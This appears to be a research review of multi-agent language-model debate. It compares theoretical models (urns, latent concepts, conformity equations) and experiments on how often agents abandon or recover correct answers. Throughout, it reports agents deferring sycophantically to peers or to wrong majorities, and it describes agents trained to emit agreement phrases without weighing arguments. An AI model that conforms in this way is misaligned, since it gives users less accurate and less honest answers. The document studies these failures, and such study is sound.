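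The test of the martingale itself is less convincing. Choi and colleagues tracked the average accuracy of the five agents over five rounds and described the curves as essentially flat. Qwen's accuracy barely changed on medicine (80.2% at the start and end) or sentence completion (79.0% to 78.7%), but it fell from 77.4% to 72.9% on GSM8K and from 49.4% to 40.5% on formal logic. The arithmetic curve starts at 54.0%, although a single Qwen agent scored 81.4% on the same questions. This gap suggests that the curves begin after the first exchange, in which case they leave out a large initial drop.

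A more direct check was to rerun the next round five times from the same starting point on formal logic, in debates where agents read only some of their peers. The agents' average accuracy before and after the round differed by at most 2.3 points. That supports the theory for those debates, but not for fully connected ones, where accuracy on formal logic fell.

Other experiments point to a downward drift in accuracy. In *The Cost of Consensus*, Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026) put ten copies of one small model through three rounds of debate on two hard benchmarks and found that the groups often did worse than a single isolated model. A martingale predicts neither gain nor loss for the average agent, so it works better as a neutral baseline than as a description of every debate.

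### When similar models share a mistake

In the urn model, each reply adds one ball, so a large majority shifts belief only gradually. *Multi-LLM Debate* (Estornell and Liu, 2024) instead assumes that a language model first infers an idea, or "latent concept", behind what it reads and then writes an answer from that idea. If the question is whether Abraham Lincoln wrote the letter in the film *Saving Private Ryan*, the concept is the scene in which a general reads the letter aloud. Under this assumption, a majority can overwhelm everything else.

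Their key assumption is that once an agent has settled on a concept, the question and the peers' replies no longer affect its answer. Each reply therefore multiplies the weight of a concept by the probability that the concept would have produced that reply. Suppose that the question alone makes the right concept four times as likely as a wrong one, and that every mistaken reply is twice as probable under the wrong concept as under the right one. After three mistaken replies, the wrong concept has gained eightfold on the right one and is twice as likely. After ten, it is 256 times as likely. These numbers are invented, but the effect is general.

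The multiplication would be valid if the replies were independent evidence. But ten copies of one model may all make the same error, and then their ten replies provide little more evidence than one.

Estornell and Liu prove three results within this framework:

- In a group of identical agents, the chance that a round changes the most likely concept approaches zero as the group grows.
- As the number of replies expressing the same concept grows, that concept alone comes to determine the next answer, and the question itself drops out.
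- The more agents share a misconception, the lower the expected accuracy of the group at the end of the debate. An agent has a misconception if it finds a wrong concept a better fit than the true one for more than half of the questions that the true concept gives rise to.

The first two results hold in the limit of very many agents or very many similar replies, whereas real debates have three to ten agents. They show the direction of the effect but not how strong it is in groups that small. The third applies to groups of any size, but it implies only that accuracy falls, not that a group with a shared misconception always ends up wrong. The assumption about concepts is also strong, because it rules out an agent noticing and correcting an error in one line of a peer's calculation, which is what debate's designers hoped for.

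Copying the majority also lowers accuracy when agents share a misconception. If each of five agents has only a 30% chance of answering a trick question correctly, a group that adopts the majority's answer is right 16.3% of the time, the same as a majority vote, whereas random copying would keep it at 30%. Estornell and Liu write that adding agents is unlikely to help, even if they are built on different models, because models learn from much of the same text and so tend to pick up the same errors.

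### How a slight leaning becomes a consensus

When a question has no single right answer, the worry is that discussion may enlarge a bias. *Emergence of Biased Consensus in Multi-Agent LLM Debates* (Okawa, 2026) adapts equations that physicists use for magnets, in which each atom tends to line up with its neighbours. In the adapted version, each agent choosing between options is drawn towards its peers' choices and its own leanings, with some randomness added. Its leanings combine a preference for the correct answer with any bias from training.

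For a large group of identical agents and two options, the equation is

*m*(next round) = tanh[(*J* × *m* + *h*) / *T*].

*m* measures the balance of opinion: 1 if everyone picks the favoured option, 0 if the group splits evenly, and −1 if nobody picks it. *J* is the strength of conformity, *h* is the agents' own leaning, and *T* is the amount of randomness. The function tanh maps any number to a value between −1 and 1.

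The outcome depends on whether *J*/*T* is above or below 1. Take *T* = 1 and a leaning of *h* = 0.05, so an agent on its own picks the favoured option 52.5% of the time. With weak conformity (*J* = 0.5), the group settles at 55%. With strong conformity (*J* = 1.5), each round enlarges the previous round's majority, and the group ends at 94%. The atoms in a magnet line up in the same way as it cools, once heat no longer shakes them apart.

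In the urn, by contrast, agents that lean 52.5% one way stay at 52.5% on average, because each agent follows an option in proportion to its share of the balls. In Okawa's equation, a conformist agent follows the larger side disproportionately often. This can also help, since the same equation would turn a slight leaning towards the truth into a correct consensus, as a vote among many agents would.

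Okawa ran two realistic experiments, each over seven rounds. In one, ten copies of GPT-4.1 Nano built stock portfolios, and the bias was the share that went to American companies. In the other, six copies of either GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 judged pairs of replies, one written by each model, and the bias was a preference for the judges' own model. Okawa varied the sampling temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses words. At temperatures below about 0.5, the bias in the first answers became a consensus within one or two rounds. Returns fell in the first experiment, and agreement with human judges fell in the second. Groups were more resistant to the bias at higher temperatures.

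The change was gradual because a group of ten is too small for a sharp threshold, as Okawa's theory also predicts. Mixing agents of different kinds made the change even more gradual and lock-in less likely. More randomness can stop a group from locking in, but it does not make the group's answer more accurate. Sampling temperature is also only a rough stand-in for *T*. In *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), raising Qwen2.5-7B's temperature from 1.0 to 1.2 did not produce more distinct answers, and accuracy dropped from 75.3% to 73.3%. Often the agent wrote the same answer in another style or even another language.

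### Confidence that tracks correctness

Zhu and colleagues use the urn model to ask what would make the expected belief in the correct answer rise. In their version, each agent states its confidence along with its answer, and its peers add a ball whose size depends on that confidence. If correct answers receive at least as large a share of an agent's total confidence as the agent's accuracy would give them, and sometimes a larger share, belief in the correct answer becomes a submartingale, meaning that its expected next value is never below its present one.

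In the earlier urn of seven red and three blue balls, suppose that agents attach a confidence weight of 0.9 to correct answers and 0.5 to wrong ones. After one exchange among five agents, the expected belief is 72.9% instead of 70%. If every answer gets 0.9, the belief stays at 70%. If wrong answers get 0.9 and correct ones 0.5, it falls to 67.0%. Asking agents how sure they are therefore helps only if they are surer when they are right.

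Language models tend to be overconfident, so Zhu and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B to state their confidence on a scale from 0 to 10. The training rewarded high confidence in correct answers and low confidence in wrong ones. A second stage rewarded the models for reaching the correct answer after reading their peers' answers and confidence. During this stage, the models began to ignore their peers and write only a final answer, so the researchers rewarded phrases such as "I agree" and "but I think", which a model can use without weighing its peers' arguments.

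Training narrowed the gap between the models' stated confidence and their actual accuracy but did not close it. On hard questions, the average gap fell from 26 to 17 points for Llama and from 22 to 15 for Qwen.

The trained groups mostly beat voting. On GPQA's science questions, the version that also chose varied opening answers scored 36.1% with Qwen, against 33.5% for a vote, and 35.2% with Llama, against 29.0%. On the full MMLU set, the gains were half a point or less. Confidence probably doesn't explain all of these gains. A comparison group with the same varied opening answers, trained to pick the best answer with no reward for confidence, scored 35.3% on GPQA with Qwen and 35.0% with Llama. For Llama, that is nearly all of the GPQA gain over voting.

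The debates also produced up to 25 answers per question, plus the extra candidates for the opening round. Zhu and colleagues do not report a vote over the same number of answers.

### An agent's own critique

A second paper from January 2026, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Self-Debate*, adds the agent's own judgement to the urn. After reading its peers, an agent adds balls for their answers and also some balls of its own choosing, which the researchers call its private critique. The advantage of the critique, δ, is the number of these balls that go to the correct answer, minus the number that would go there if the agent merely repeated its current belief. The expected belief in the correct answer then rises in each round by

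δ / (balls already in the urn + balls added in this round).

If δ is zero, the belief is a martingale again. If the agent's own judgement is worse than the belief it already holds, δ is negative and discussion makes the agent less accurate.

Suppose the urn holds ten balls, seven of them red, and the agent adds five for its peers' answers and two for its own critique, with 90% of the critique's weight on the correct answer. Then δ is 1.8 − 1.4 = 0.4, and the belief rises by 0.4/17, or 2.4 points. If δ stays at 0.4, the next two rounds add 1.7 and 1.3 points, because the same 0.4 is divided by a larger total each time. Even an agent with good judgement therefore gains less each round.

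Meanwhile, the agents read more and more of the same text, so their answers become correlated. Liu and colleagues calculate the effective number of voters as *N* / (1 + (*N* − 1) × ρ), where *N* is the actual number and ρ is the correlation. Five voters with a correlation of 0.5 count as only about 1.7 independent ones. Shrinking gains and a weakening vote would together explain why accuracy in debates often rises at first, peaks early and then declines.

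To raise δ, Liu and colleagues trained models on pairs of their own solutions that gave different answers. A model wrote eight solutions to a mathematics problem, and the training software picked one with the most common answer and one with the second most common. The model read both, wrote new solutions and earned a reward for each correct one. The comparison model got the usual training on single solutions.

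Five ordinarily trained copies of Qwen3-8B averaged 54.2% on four mathematics sets by voting and 53.6% after one exchange of debate. Copies with the new training averaged 56.7% by voting and 61.6% after debating, a gain of 4.9 points. With similar training, Qwen3-4B gained 3.5 points from debate, although debate still lowered its score by 1.1 points on the easiest set. The balance of useful over harmful revisions also improved, from 2.0 to 7.2 on the researchers' measure.

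The gain does not show that debate beats voting with an equal budget, since the debate used ten answers and the vote five. A vote over 32 isolated answers from the trained Qwen3-8B (four on the largest set) averaged 65.0%, compared with 61.6% for the debate. But that vote used more answers than the debate on three of the four sets, and Liu and colleagues did not report a vote over ten. Two of the sets also have only 30 problems each.

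### Arguments that can be checked

The case for debate is strongest on questions where agents can recognise a correct argument once someone has made it. In the example of five agents who are each right 70% of the time, suppose that any agent who reads the correct answer sees that it is correct and adopts it. The group then fails only if all five start out wrong, so it is right 99.8% of the time. Debate would then be much more accurate than a blind vote or a rule of copying the majority, because one correct agent would be enough to correct the other four.

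Choi and colleagues simulated something similar by locking in an agent's answer as soon as it was correct. No real system could do this, since the software would have to know the answers. Over five rounds, Qwen's average accuracy rose to 82.9%, six points above voting. On formal logic it reached 68.3%, compared with 50.0% for ordinary debate and 54.0% for voting. The agents in ordinary debate had access to the same correct answers and arguments, so they could have kept much of the accuracy that debate lost on these sets.

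Whether variety helps also depends on whether agents can recognise a right answer. Zhu and colleagues sampled ten answers and started the debate with the five whose results were most distinct. The chance that at least one of the five was right rose from 79.2% to 91.0% for Qwen and from 74.2% to 90.3% for Llama. But this selection drops repeated answers, and the correct answer is usually the most repeated. If the ten contain six right answers and four different wrong ones, a random five contains three right answers on average, while the most varied five contains one. Agents that copy random peers would then do worse than with a random five, and only agents that can pick out the right answer would benefit from the variety.

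The results were mixed, as expected. With Qwen, varied openings without any further training beat voting on most sets, for example by 2.8 points on CSQA. On the full MMLU set, both models scored about two points lower with varied openings than with voting.

Mathematics is well suited to this kind of checking because an agent can redo a step. Liu and colleagues tested how far the skill carries over by giving their mathematics-trained agents questions about common sense, sentence completion, medicine and the helpfulness of replies. For the version that had done best in mathematics, discussion raised the average score by 0.2 points. Even in mathematics, a judge model gave critiques written by the trained Qwen3-4B agents 3.7 points out of 9, compared with 3.2 for agents with ordinary training.

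## How often do agents give up correct answers in debate?

Several research teams have counted how often debating agents switch to the correct answer and how often they switch away from it. The rates are easy to misread because the teams divide these counts by different totals.

Two rates are especially useful. The loss rate is the share of correct answers that agents abandon, and the recovery rate is the share of wrong answers that agents replace with the correct one. Suppose that 80 out of 100 agents are right, the loss rate is 10% and the recovery rate is 30%. Eight agents make harmful revisions and six make beneficial ones, so accuracy falls to 78%, even though a wrong agent was three times as likely to improve as a right agent was to get worse. If only 50 agents had been right, the same rates would have produced 5 harmful revisions and 15 beneficial ones, and accuracy would have risen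 to 60%. Harm and benefit cancel out when the agents' accuracy equals

recovery rate / (recovery rate + loss rate),

which is 75% in this example. An exchange with these rates helps a group that starts below 75% and hurts one that starts above it.

In *Beyond Answer Sharing*, Bao, Du and colleagues (2026) divided the recovery rate by the loss rate for four copies of Qwen3-30B-A3B that debated for five rounds. On 90 problems from AIME, a high-school mathematics competition, the ratio was 0.85, so a correct agent was more likely to drop its answer than a wrong agent was to find the right one. At that ratio, recovered and lost answers balance when accuracy is 46%. These agents were right only about 30% of the time, so debate could still help them, and they finished at 29.8%, against 23.1% for a single copy. On GPQA Diamond and on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions,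 the ratio was above 1, yet debaters beat a single copy by only about one point.

Neither rate includes switches from one wrong answer to another. In *Not All Flips Are Conformity* (2026), these switches made up just over a third of the answers that agents adopted because of a peer's reasoning.

### Groups of strong and weak models

Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025), in *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, tested whether a weak member lowers a group's accuracy. They formed ten groups of three from GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, which scored 82.6%, 55.6% and 34.0% on MMLU when working alone. Each group debated for two rounds on 100 questions per task, and the researchers repeated the experiment five times. They compared the final majority vote with a majority vote on the answers the agents gave before debating. The table shows percentage accuracy before and after debate for eight of the groups.

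| Group | CSQA | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three GPT-4o-mini | 75.6 → 74.8 | 81.4 → 82.2 | 94.0 → 94.4 |
| Two GPT-4o-mini, one Mistral | 74.6 → 72.4 | 82.8 → 80.8 | 93.4 → 93.0 |
| One GPT-4o-mini, two Llama | 66.2 → 64.4 | 65.0 → 68.0 | 88.4 → 92.8 |
| One of each | 66.6 → 65.4 | 57.8 → 63.4 | 86.8 → 90.2 |
| One GPT-4o-mini, two Mistral | 62.4 → 59.4 | 65.8 → 58.8 | 90.2 → 87.8 |
| Three Llama | 63.0 → 58.6 | 61.6 → 57.8 | 87.6 → 84.2 |
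| Two Llama, one Mistral | 58.2 → 50.2 | 51.8 → 43.6 | 82.6 → 75.8 |
| One Llama, two Mistral | 53.4 → 46.8 | 40.0 → 28.0 | 61.0 → 64.8 |

Across ten groups and three tasks, accuracy fell in 21 of 30 cases, including every group on CSQA. The group of two Llamas and a Mistral lost between 6.8 and 8.2 points on every task, about twice as much as the group of three Llamas. The group of one Llama and two Mistrals had the largest loss, 12 points on MMLU, and ended up less accurate than a single Mistral.

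Wynn and colleagues stress that debate can hurt even when strong models outnumber weak ones. Their evidence is good for groups of two Llamas and a Mistral, but weak for groups of two copies of GPT-4o-mini and a Mistral, which lost at most 2.2 points, with standard errors mostly between one and three.

Debate also produced some clear gains, mainly on GSM8K and in groups that included GPT-4o-mini and Llama. These groups still did worse on MMLU than GPT-4o-mini alone. No group with just one copy of GPT-4o-mini finished above 68%, so a user who knew it was the strongest model would have done better to ask it alone.

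Wynn and colleagues found that agents changed from correct to wrong answers more often than from wrong to correct. They infer that strong agents yield to weak peers more readily than weak agents learn from strong ones. The total number of changes in each direction can't support this inference alone, because a model that is right on 83% of questions has almost five correct answers it could abandon for every wrong answer it could correct.

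One of their examples asks how much more likely a die is to land above 3 than to land on an even number twice in a row. GPT-4o-mini correctly subtracted 25% from 50% and answered 25. After reading replies from Llama and Mistral, it wrote that the chance of a second even number is two in six, as though the first number rolled could not come up again, and changed its answer to 33.33.

Wynn and colleagues, like Du and colleagues, suspect that training on human feedback makes models too agreeable, but did not test this. Their prompt may also have encouraged agents to change their answers, since it asked each agent, "can you give an updated answer?"

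*SLMJury* (2026) tested debate among three copies of Qwen3-4B acting as judges. When the copies disagreed at first, wrong peers swayed the correct agent in 35% to 40% of cases. The paper doesn't report how often wrong agents switched to the correct answer, but debate lowered accuracy only from 87.8% to 87.0%, so either the copies rarely disagreed at first or corrections made up for most of the correct answers lost.

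Nilayam, Ramanna and colleagues (2026) ran a more controlled test of mixed groups in *Borrowed Strength, Imported Risk*. They kept two copies of one model in each group and changed only the third member. The table shows how two Qwen-7B agents revised their answers to 262 hard mathematics problems after one exchange.

| Third member | Wrong answers corrected | Correct answers lost |
|---|---|---|
| Another Qwen-7B | 2.9% | 2.1% |
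| Gemma-3-12B | 25.3% | 4.7% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 42.9% | 2.2% |

A stronger peer therefore mostly corrected mistakes. Nilayam and colleagues instead tested a weaker peer by adding Qwen-7B to two copies of Gemma-3-12B. On the 300 MuSiQue questions they used, Qwen was 10.8 points less accurate than Gemma. Compared with using three Gemmas, adding Qwen raised the recovery rate by 9.7 points and the loss rate by 9.3, but improved accuracy by only 1.2 points.

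These results are compatible with those of Wynn and colleagues, because Nilayam and colleagues measured how much the two matching agents gained, not whether the group beat its best member. In the five settings where they made that comparison, the group's majority never beat the best accuracy of its most influential member.

### Escaping a wrong majority

When an agent and most of its group are wrong, little in the discussion prompts the agent to correct itself. *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?* (Wu, Li and Li, 2025) measured how often agents in this position correct themselves, using logic puzzles. The agents must work out from characters' statements which characters are knights, who always tell the truth, knaves, who always lie, and spies, who may do either.

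In one puzzle, Rachel says that she and Violet have the same role. Violet says that Rachel is telling the truth, and Olivia says that only one of them is. Violet's statement is true exactly when Rachel's is, so Olivia's must be false. Any agent that reads this argument can check it.

Most groups had three different models. Each agent first assigned a role to every character. The group then discussed the characters one at a time, and the agents could revise all their answers after each discussion. At the end they voted on each character's role, and GPT-5 decided when there was no majority.

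A vote on the blind answers solved 17.3% of four-character puzzles, and the final vote solved 69.3%. Accuracy rose from 6.0% to 46.7% on six-character puzzles and from 3.3% to 36.0% on eight-character puzzles.

These gains don't show that debate beats voting when both use the same number of replies. For a six-character puzzle, each agent wrote 14 replies (an opening answer, two replies per character and a final answer), while the blind vote counted only one from each agent. The blind vote was also an unusually weak baseline. It solved 17.3% of four-character puzzles, while the average agent solved 35.3% alone, probably because weaker agents often outvoted a strong one. GPT-5's tie-breaking may also have helped the final score.

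Wu and colleagues then sorted agents by whether they were in the majority before each discussion and whether they were right. Agents in a correct majority ended the discussion with the correct answer more than 97% of the time, so fewer than 3% of them made a harmful revision. Among agents in a wrong majority, beneficial revisions depended on the model:

- Gemini 2.5 Flash corrected itself 34.4% of the time.
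- GPT-5 mini corrected itself 30.0% of the time.
- Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite corrected itself 3.6% of the time.

A low escape rate does not prove that an agent deferred to its peers. An agent in a wrong majority made the same mistake as the others, perhaps because the puzzle was hard for all of them, and might have repeated it alone. Wu and colleagues did not have isolated agents revise their answers, so they could not separate the two explanations. They did find that agents in a correct minority kept their answers more often than agents in a wrong minority corrected theirs, so agents were not simply following the majority.

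Model strength most clearly predicted whether an agent corrected a wrong answer, but teammates also mattered, since Flash-Lite's correction rate varied with the group it was in. Agents also did better when they followed good arguments. Wu and colleagues asked DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, to rate the agents' reasons for agreeing or disagreeing. Agents that followed highly rated reasons ended up correct more than 90% of the time, while most models that did not were correct less than 55% of the time. However, DeepSeek-R1 saw each puzzle's solution and gave its highest ratings to agents that spotted real errors. Its ratings therefore partly measured whether an agent was right, which makes the link with accuracy look stronger than it is.

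In an analysis of 745 debates, groups that began without a clear majority ended with 8.5 percentage points more roles correct than groups that began with one, after adjusting for initial accuracy and other factors. This fits Hu and colleagues' finding that debate does least harm when the blind votes all differ. Each extra agent was associated with a gain of 6.6 points, but Wu and colleagues enlarged groups by adding the strongest model, so group size may not explain the gain. Neither a second full pass of discussion nor letting agents see one another's confidence made a clear difference.

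Agents rarely broke from a wrong majority, but these changes contributed more to final accuracy than any other kind, and they mattered more on larger puzzles.

### Ten copies, with and without peers

Bertalanič and Fortuna removed differences in ability by using ten copies of the same model, either Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B or Ministral-3-8B. Each agent answered once and then revised its answer twice under one of three conditions:

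- In debate, it read short versions of the other nine agents' reasoning.
- In isolated self-correction, it saw only its own previous answer.
- In the irrelevant-text condition, it read reasoning about unrelated problems, which lengthened its prompt without offering an answer to copy.

In every condition the ten agents then voted, so all three conditions used the same number of answers. The questions came from GSM-Hard, a version of GSM8K with larger and less common numbers, and from MMLU-Hard, five difficult MMLU subjects that the researchers selected. Qwen answered 1,017 GSM-Hard questions, and the other tests used 100 questions each. The researchers ran everything three times. The first three columns of figures in the table give the group's accuracy in percent, and the last two give the percentage loss and recovery rates for the debaters in the final exchange.

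| Task and model | Debate | Irrelevant text | Isolated | Loss rate | Recovery rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM-Hard, Qwen | 58.8 | 63.2 | 61.0 | 6.9 | 18.8 |
| GSM-Hard, Ministral | 20.7 | 31.3 | 48.3 | 70.0 | 10.7 |
| GSM-Hard, Llama | 39.3 | 40.3 | 41.0 | 10.9 | 8.0 |
| MMLU-Hard, Qwen | 60.7 | 65.0 | 66.7 | 12.9 | 18.9 |
| MMLU-Hard, Ministral | 62.0 | 65.3 | 65.3 | 14.8 | 17.7 |
| MMLU-Hard, Llama | 45.0 | 43.7 | 47.7 | 21.4 | 15.8 |

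Debate scored lower than isolated self-correction in all six tests, though the gaps for Llama were not statistically significant. On MMLU-Hard, ten isolated copies of Qwen scored 66.7% by voting, while a single copy answering once scored 57.3%. A single copy with a larger word limit and instructions to check its work also scored 66.7%, using 619 tokens per question compared with 17,401 for debate. But on GSM-Hard, this single-copy method scored only 43.5%, well below debate.

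Bertalanič and Fortuna describe three ways debate fails, including sycophantic conformity, in which agents give up their own reasoning for the majority's answer. As evidence, they report that up to 85.5% of agents gave the answer most common among their peers. That figure, from Qwen on MMLU-Hard, includes agents that had agreed with the majority from the start, and on average 87.2% of the ten copies already gave the same answer in the blind round. A better sign of conformity is that agreement ended higher in debate (90.1%) than in isolation (81.7%). On GSM-Hard, Qwen's figures were 83.5% and 73.0%.

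Agents can also fail through contextual fragility, where extra text in the prompt disrupts correct reasoning. In the most extreme case, Ministral agents abandoned 70.0% of their correct answers in the final exchange on GSM-Hard and corrected only 10.7% of their wrong ones. Irrelevant text also cut the group's accuracy from 48.3% to 31.3%, which suggests that more than half of the damage came from reading extra text of any kind. On MMLU-Hard, Ministral corrected wrong answers slightly more often than it abandoned correct ones.

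The third failure, consensus collapse, occurs when the vote discards a correct answer that at least one agent gave. After debate on GSM-Hard, at least one Ministral agent was right on 53.0% of questions, but the vote was right on only 20.7%. Isolated groups also lose correct answers this way, and on MMLU-Hard they lost more. For Llama, the vote's accuracy was 24.3 points below the share of questions that at least one agent got right after debate, and 41.7 points below it in isolation. The bigger problem with debate there was that it removed correct answers before the vote. At least one Llama agent was right on 69.3% of questions after debate, compared with 89.3% after isolated self-correction.

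Bertalanič and Fortuna blame the vote for Qwen's poor result on MMLU-Hard, because its debaters had a higher recovery rate (18.9% of wrong answers corrected) than loss rate (12.9% of correct answers abandoned). A simpler explanation is that the debaters had more correct answers to lose than wrong answers to fix. They were right about 60% of the time, and those rates balance at an accuracy of 59%. Harmful and beneficial revisions each came to a little under 8% of all answers, so they cancelled out. Voting added 4.5 points to the average agent's accuracy when agents answered in isolation, but only 0.8 points in debate, where their answers had become more alike.

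When isolated and debating groups answered the same questions, each solved some that the other missed. On GSM-Hard, isolated Ministral groups solved 33.3% of questions that debating groups got wrong, while debating groups solved 5.7% that isolated groups got wrong. The two figures were much closer for Qwen, at 5.6% and 3.4%, and for Llama, at 6.7% and 5.0%. In 56% of the Ministral cases where only the isolated group succeeded, a majority of the debaters had been right in the blind round.

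Smaller follow-up tests gave mixed results. Ten copies of the larger Qwen2.5-32B scored 58.6% on GSM-Hard after debate and 63.0% in isolation, and no debating group changed its answer between the second and third rounds. On MMLU-Hard, Qwen3-8B, a reasoning model, scored 90.0% after debate, 87.0% after isolated self-correction, and 86.0% by a vote on the blind answers. In the first exchange, 3.3% of its agents' answers changed from wrong to correct and 0.6% from correct to wrong. On GSM-Hard, it scored 72.0% after debate and 73.6% after isolated self-correction. Each task had only 100 questions, so the differences between debate and self-correction are too small to show whether reasoning models benefit from debate.

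### Why the three designs disagree

Wynn and colleagues, Wu and colleagues, and Bertalanič and Fortuna all had agents read one another's reasoning, then took a majority vote on questions with known answers. All three found that discussion could lead agents to abandon correct answers. Accuracy still rose by 33 to 52 points in Wu and colleagues' logic puzzles, but it usually fell in Wynn and colleagues' groups. Bertalanič and Fortuna's debating groups beat a single answer in four of six tests but never beat agents that revised their own answers in isolation.

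Starting accuracy probably explains part of the difference. The average agent initially solved between 23% and 35% of the logic puzzles, depending on puzzle size, so there were many errors to correct and few right answers to lose. GPT-4o-mini started at 75% to 93% on the tasks Wynn and colleagues used. Agents can also check an argument about a logic puzzle step by step, which is harder with a common-sense question about what else a concert hall can be used for.

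The studies also used different baselines. Wynn and colleagues and Wu and colleagues compared debate with a vote on the answers agents gave before seeing their peers', so they could not tell how agents would have revised without peers. Bertalanič and Fortuna also had agents revise alone or after reading irrelevant text. In the final exchange on GSM-Hard, Qwen2.5-7B agents lost 6.9% of their correct answers in debate, 7.1% after reading irrelevant text and 6.2% in isolation. The agents would probably have lost most of the answers they lost in debate even without peers.

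## Do agents yield to their peers, or would they have changed anyway?

An agent that changes its answer during a debate has not necessarily conformed. It may have been following an instruction to reconsider, the extra text may have disrupted its reasoning, or it may have given a different answer on a second try, as language models often do. Bertalanič and Fortuna's Qwen agents dropped correct answers nearly as often when working alone as in debate.

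An agent conforms when it changes an answer that it would have kept without its peers. A debate transcript cannot show what the agent would have done alone, so a researcher has to run the same agent twice from the same starting answer, once with peers and once without. If 40 of 100 agents change their answers after reading their peers' responses, and 30 of those 40 also change when asked to think again alone, only the other ten can count as conforming.

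### The same agents with and without peers

In *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, researchers ran this comparison on five copies of GPT-4o and 4,900 questions from MMLU-Pro. The copies disagreed on 1,048 questions in the blind round. The researchers followed up 1,040 of these, which gave them 5,200 pairs of an agent and a question. Each agent then answered again in three separate calls, all starting from its own blind answer:

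- In self-reflection, the agent saw only its own earlier answer and an instruction to reconsider.
- In the answers-only condition, it also saw the other four agents' answers.
- In the full-reasoning condition, it saw their answers and their reasoning.

The table shows the results. The first two columns cover the disputed questions, and the last two cover all 4,900.

| Condition | Answers changed (%) | Agents correct (%) | Majority vote correct (%) | Tokens per question |
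|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blind round | – | 36.9 | 76.22 | 3,500 |
| Self-reflection | 37.0 | 42.2 | 77.35 | 4,469 |
| Peers' answers only | 46.9 | 44.5 | 77.18 | 4,522 |
| Peers' answers and reasoning | 50.6 | 45.9 | 77.35 | 7,019 |

More than a third of the answers changed with no peers present. Seeing the peers' answers added about ten percentage points, and seeing their reasoning added about four more.

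The researchers counted an agent as conforming only if it kept its answer in self-reflection but switched to a peer's answer in the answers-only condition. Of the 3,277 agents that kept their answers in self-reflection, 960 (29.3%) switched. Those 960 make up 39% of all the changes in the answers-only condition, so counting every change as conformity would have overstated it about two and a half times.

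Another 487 agents resisted the bare answers but changed their own after seeing reasoning. Of these, 146 went from a wrong answer to the correct one, 166 went from the correct answer to a wrong one, and 175 switched between wrong answers. If good arguments persuade better than bad ones, most of these agents should have ended up correct.

Peers' reasoning also did not improve the group's final answers overall. Compared with self-reflection, it corrected the majority vote on 107 questions and made it wrong on another 107, while using 57% more tokens. Individual agents did become more accurate, but an agent that adopts its peers' answer often picks one that was already winning, which leaves the vote unchanged.

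The no-peer control has weaknesses. Three identical blind calls to GPT-4o on the GPQA Diamond questions gave different answers in 22.4% of the possible pairs, even at a sampling temperature of zero. Some of the 960 agents might therefore have switched if tried alone a second time, and some that changed alone might have yielded to peers anyway. The control's results also depend on the wording of the prompt. GPT-4o changed 8.8% of its GPQA answers when told to answer again and 16.7% when told to reconsider. The instruction to reconsider may suggest to the model that its first answer was wrong.

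Other models had very different baselines. On MMLU-Pro questions where copies of the same model disagreed, DeepSeek-V4-Flash changed 11.9% of its answers in self-reflection and Qwen3-Plus changed 74.1%. Qwen3-Plus changed only 47.8% after seeing its peers' answers, so seeing them seems to have made it change less often. Among agents that kept their answers in self-reflection, about 22% of the DeepSeek agents and 39% of the Qwen agents switched to a peer's answer after seeing it.

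### Whether a correct answer was there to copy

The 960 cases of strict conformity include 349 beneficial revisions, 295 harmful ones and 316 switches between wrong answers. Some online listings still carry the abstract of the June 2026 version of *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, which calls conformity "predominantly harmful" in the replications with other models, with 57% to 77% of cases going from correct to wrong. In the October version, however, beneficial revisions are at least as common as harmful ones in all eight combinations of model and benchmark. The difference is statistically clear only for GPT-4o on MMLU-Pro, where 54.2% of the revisions that altered correctness were beneficial (95% interval 50.5% to 57.9%).

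These counts depend on which answers the peers gave. Of the 1,811 agents that started wrong and kept their answers when alone, 891 had no peer with the correct answer, so copying could not help them. Of the 920 that had such a peer, 38% adopted the correct answer. Among the 1,466 agents that started right, 20% gave up their answers.

That comparison is still uneven, because correct agents usually had more peers on their side. The researchers therefore matched agents by the number of peers who shared their answer. After matching, 33.1% of wrong agents adopted the correct answer and 24.4% of right agents adopted a wrong one. With peers' reasoning included, the figures were 40.4% and 32.1%.

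A further experiment varied how many peers were correct. The researchers took 250 GPT-4o agents that had started wrong and had kept their answers alone, and wrote the four peers' answers themselves:

| Correct peers out of four | Agents that ended up correct (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 5.6 |
| One | 14.0 |
| Two | 61.2 |
| Three | 89.2 |

One correct peer helped GPT-4o little against three that agreed on a wrong answer. A second correct peer, which ended the wrong answer's majority, helped much more. These peers gave no arguments, so the experiment shows only how strongly GPT-4o responds to how many peers give each answer.

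### Six peers who all agree

Qu, Fu and Hu (2026) reached a more pessimistic conclusion in *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct*. They gave 2,500 multiple-choice questions to four open-weight models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Each model answered alone, then read short messages from six invented peers, such as "I am leaning toward (D)", and answered again.

In the baseline condition, three peers gave the correct answer and the other three each gave a different wrong one. Models abandoned 15.6% of their correct answers and corrected 32.7% of their wrong ones. When all six peers gave the same wrong answer, models abandoned 62.9% of their correct answers, 47 points more than at baseline. When all six gave the correct answer, models corrected 51.5% of their wrong ones, an increase of 19 points.

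The baseline exaggerates this contrast because it already favours the correct answer, with three of the six peers correct. Making all six correct adds three correct votes, while making all six wrong removes three correct votes and gives all six votes to a single wrong answer. The final rates, 62.9% and 51.5%, are a fairer comparison, and they differ by only 11 points.

The average also hides large differences between the models, as the table shows.

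| Model | Correct answers lost to six wrong peers (%) | Wrong answers fixed by six correct peers (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 95.5 | 98.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 79.6 | 59.0 |
| Mistral-7B | 61.3 | 39.9 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 18.4 | 5.0 |

Qwen followed a unanimous group almost every time, whether the group was right or wrong, while Gemma rarely did. Only the other three models were easier to mislead than to correct.

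Qu and colleagues offer two explanations. First, the peer agents gave no reasons for their answers, and an answer alone may be enough to raise doubt but not to solve a problem. Second, the questions a model first gets wrong are usually harder than those it gets right.

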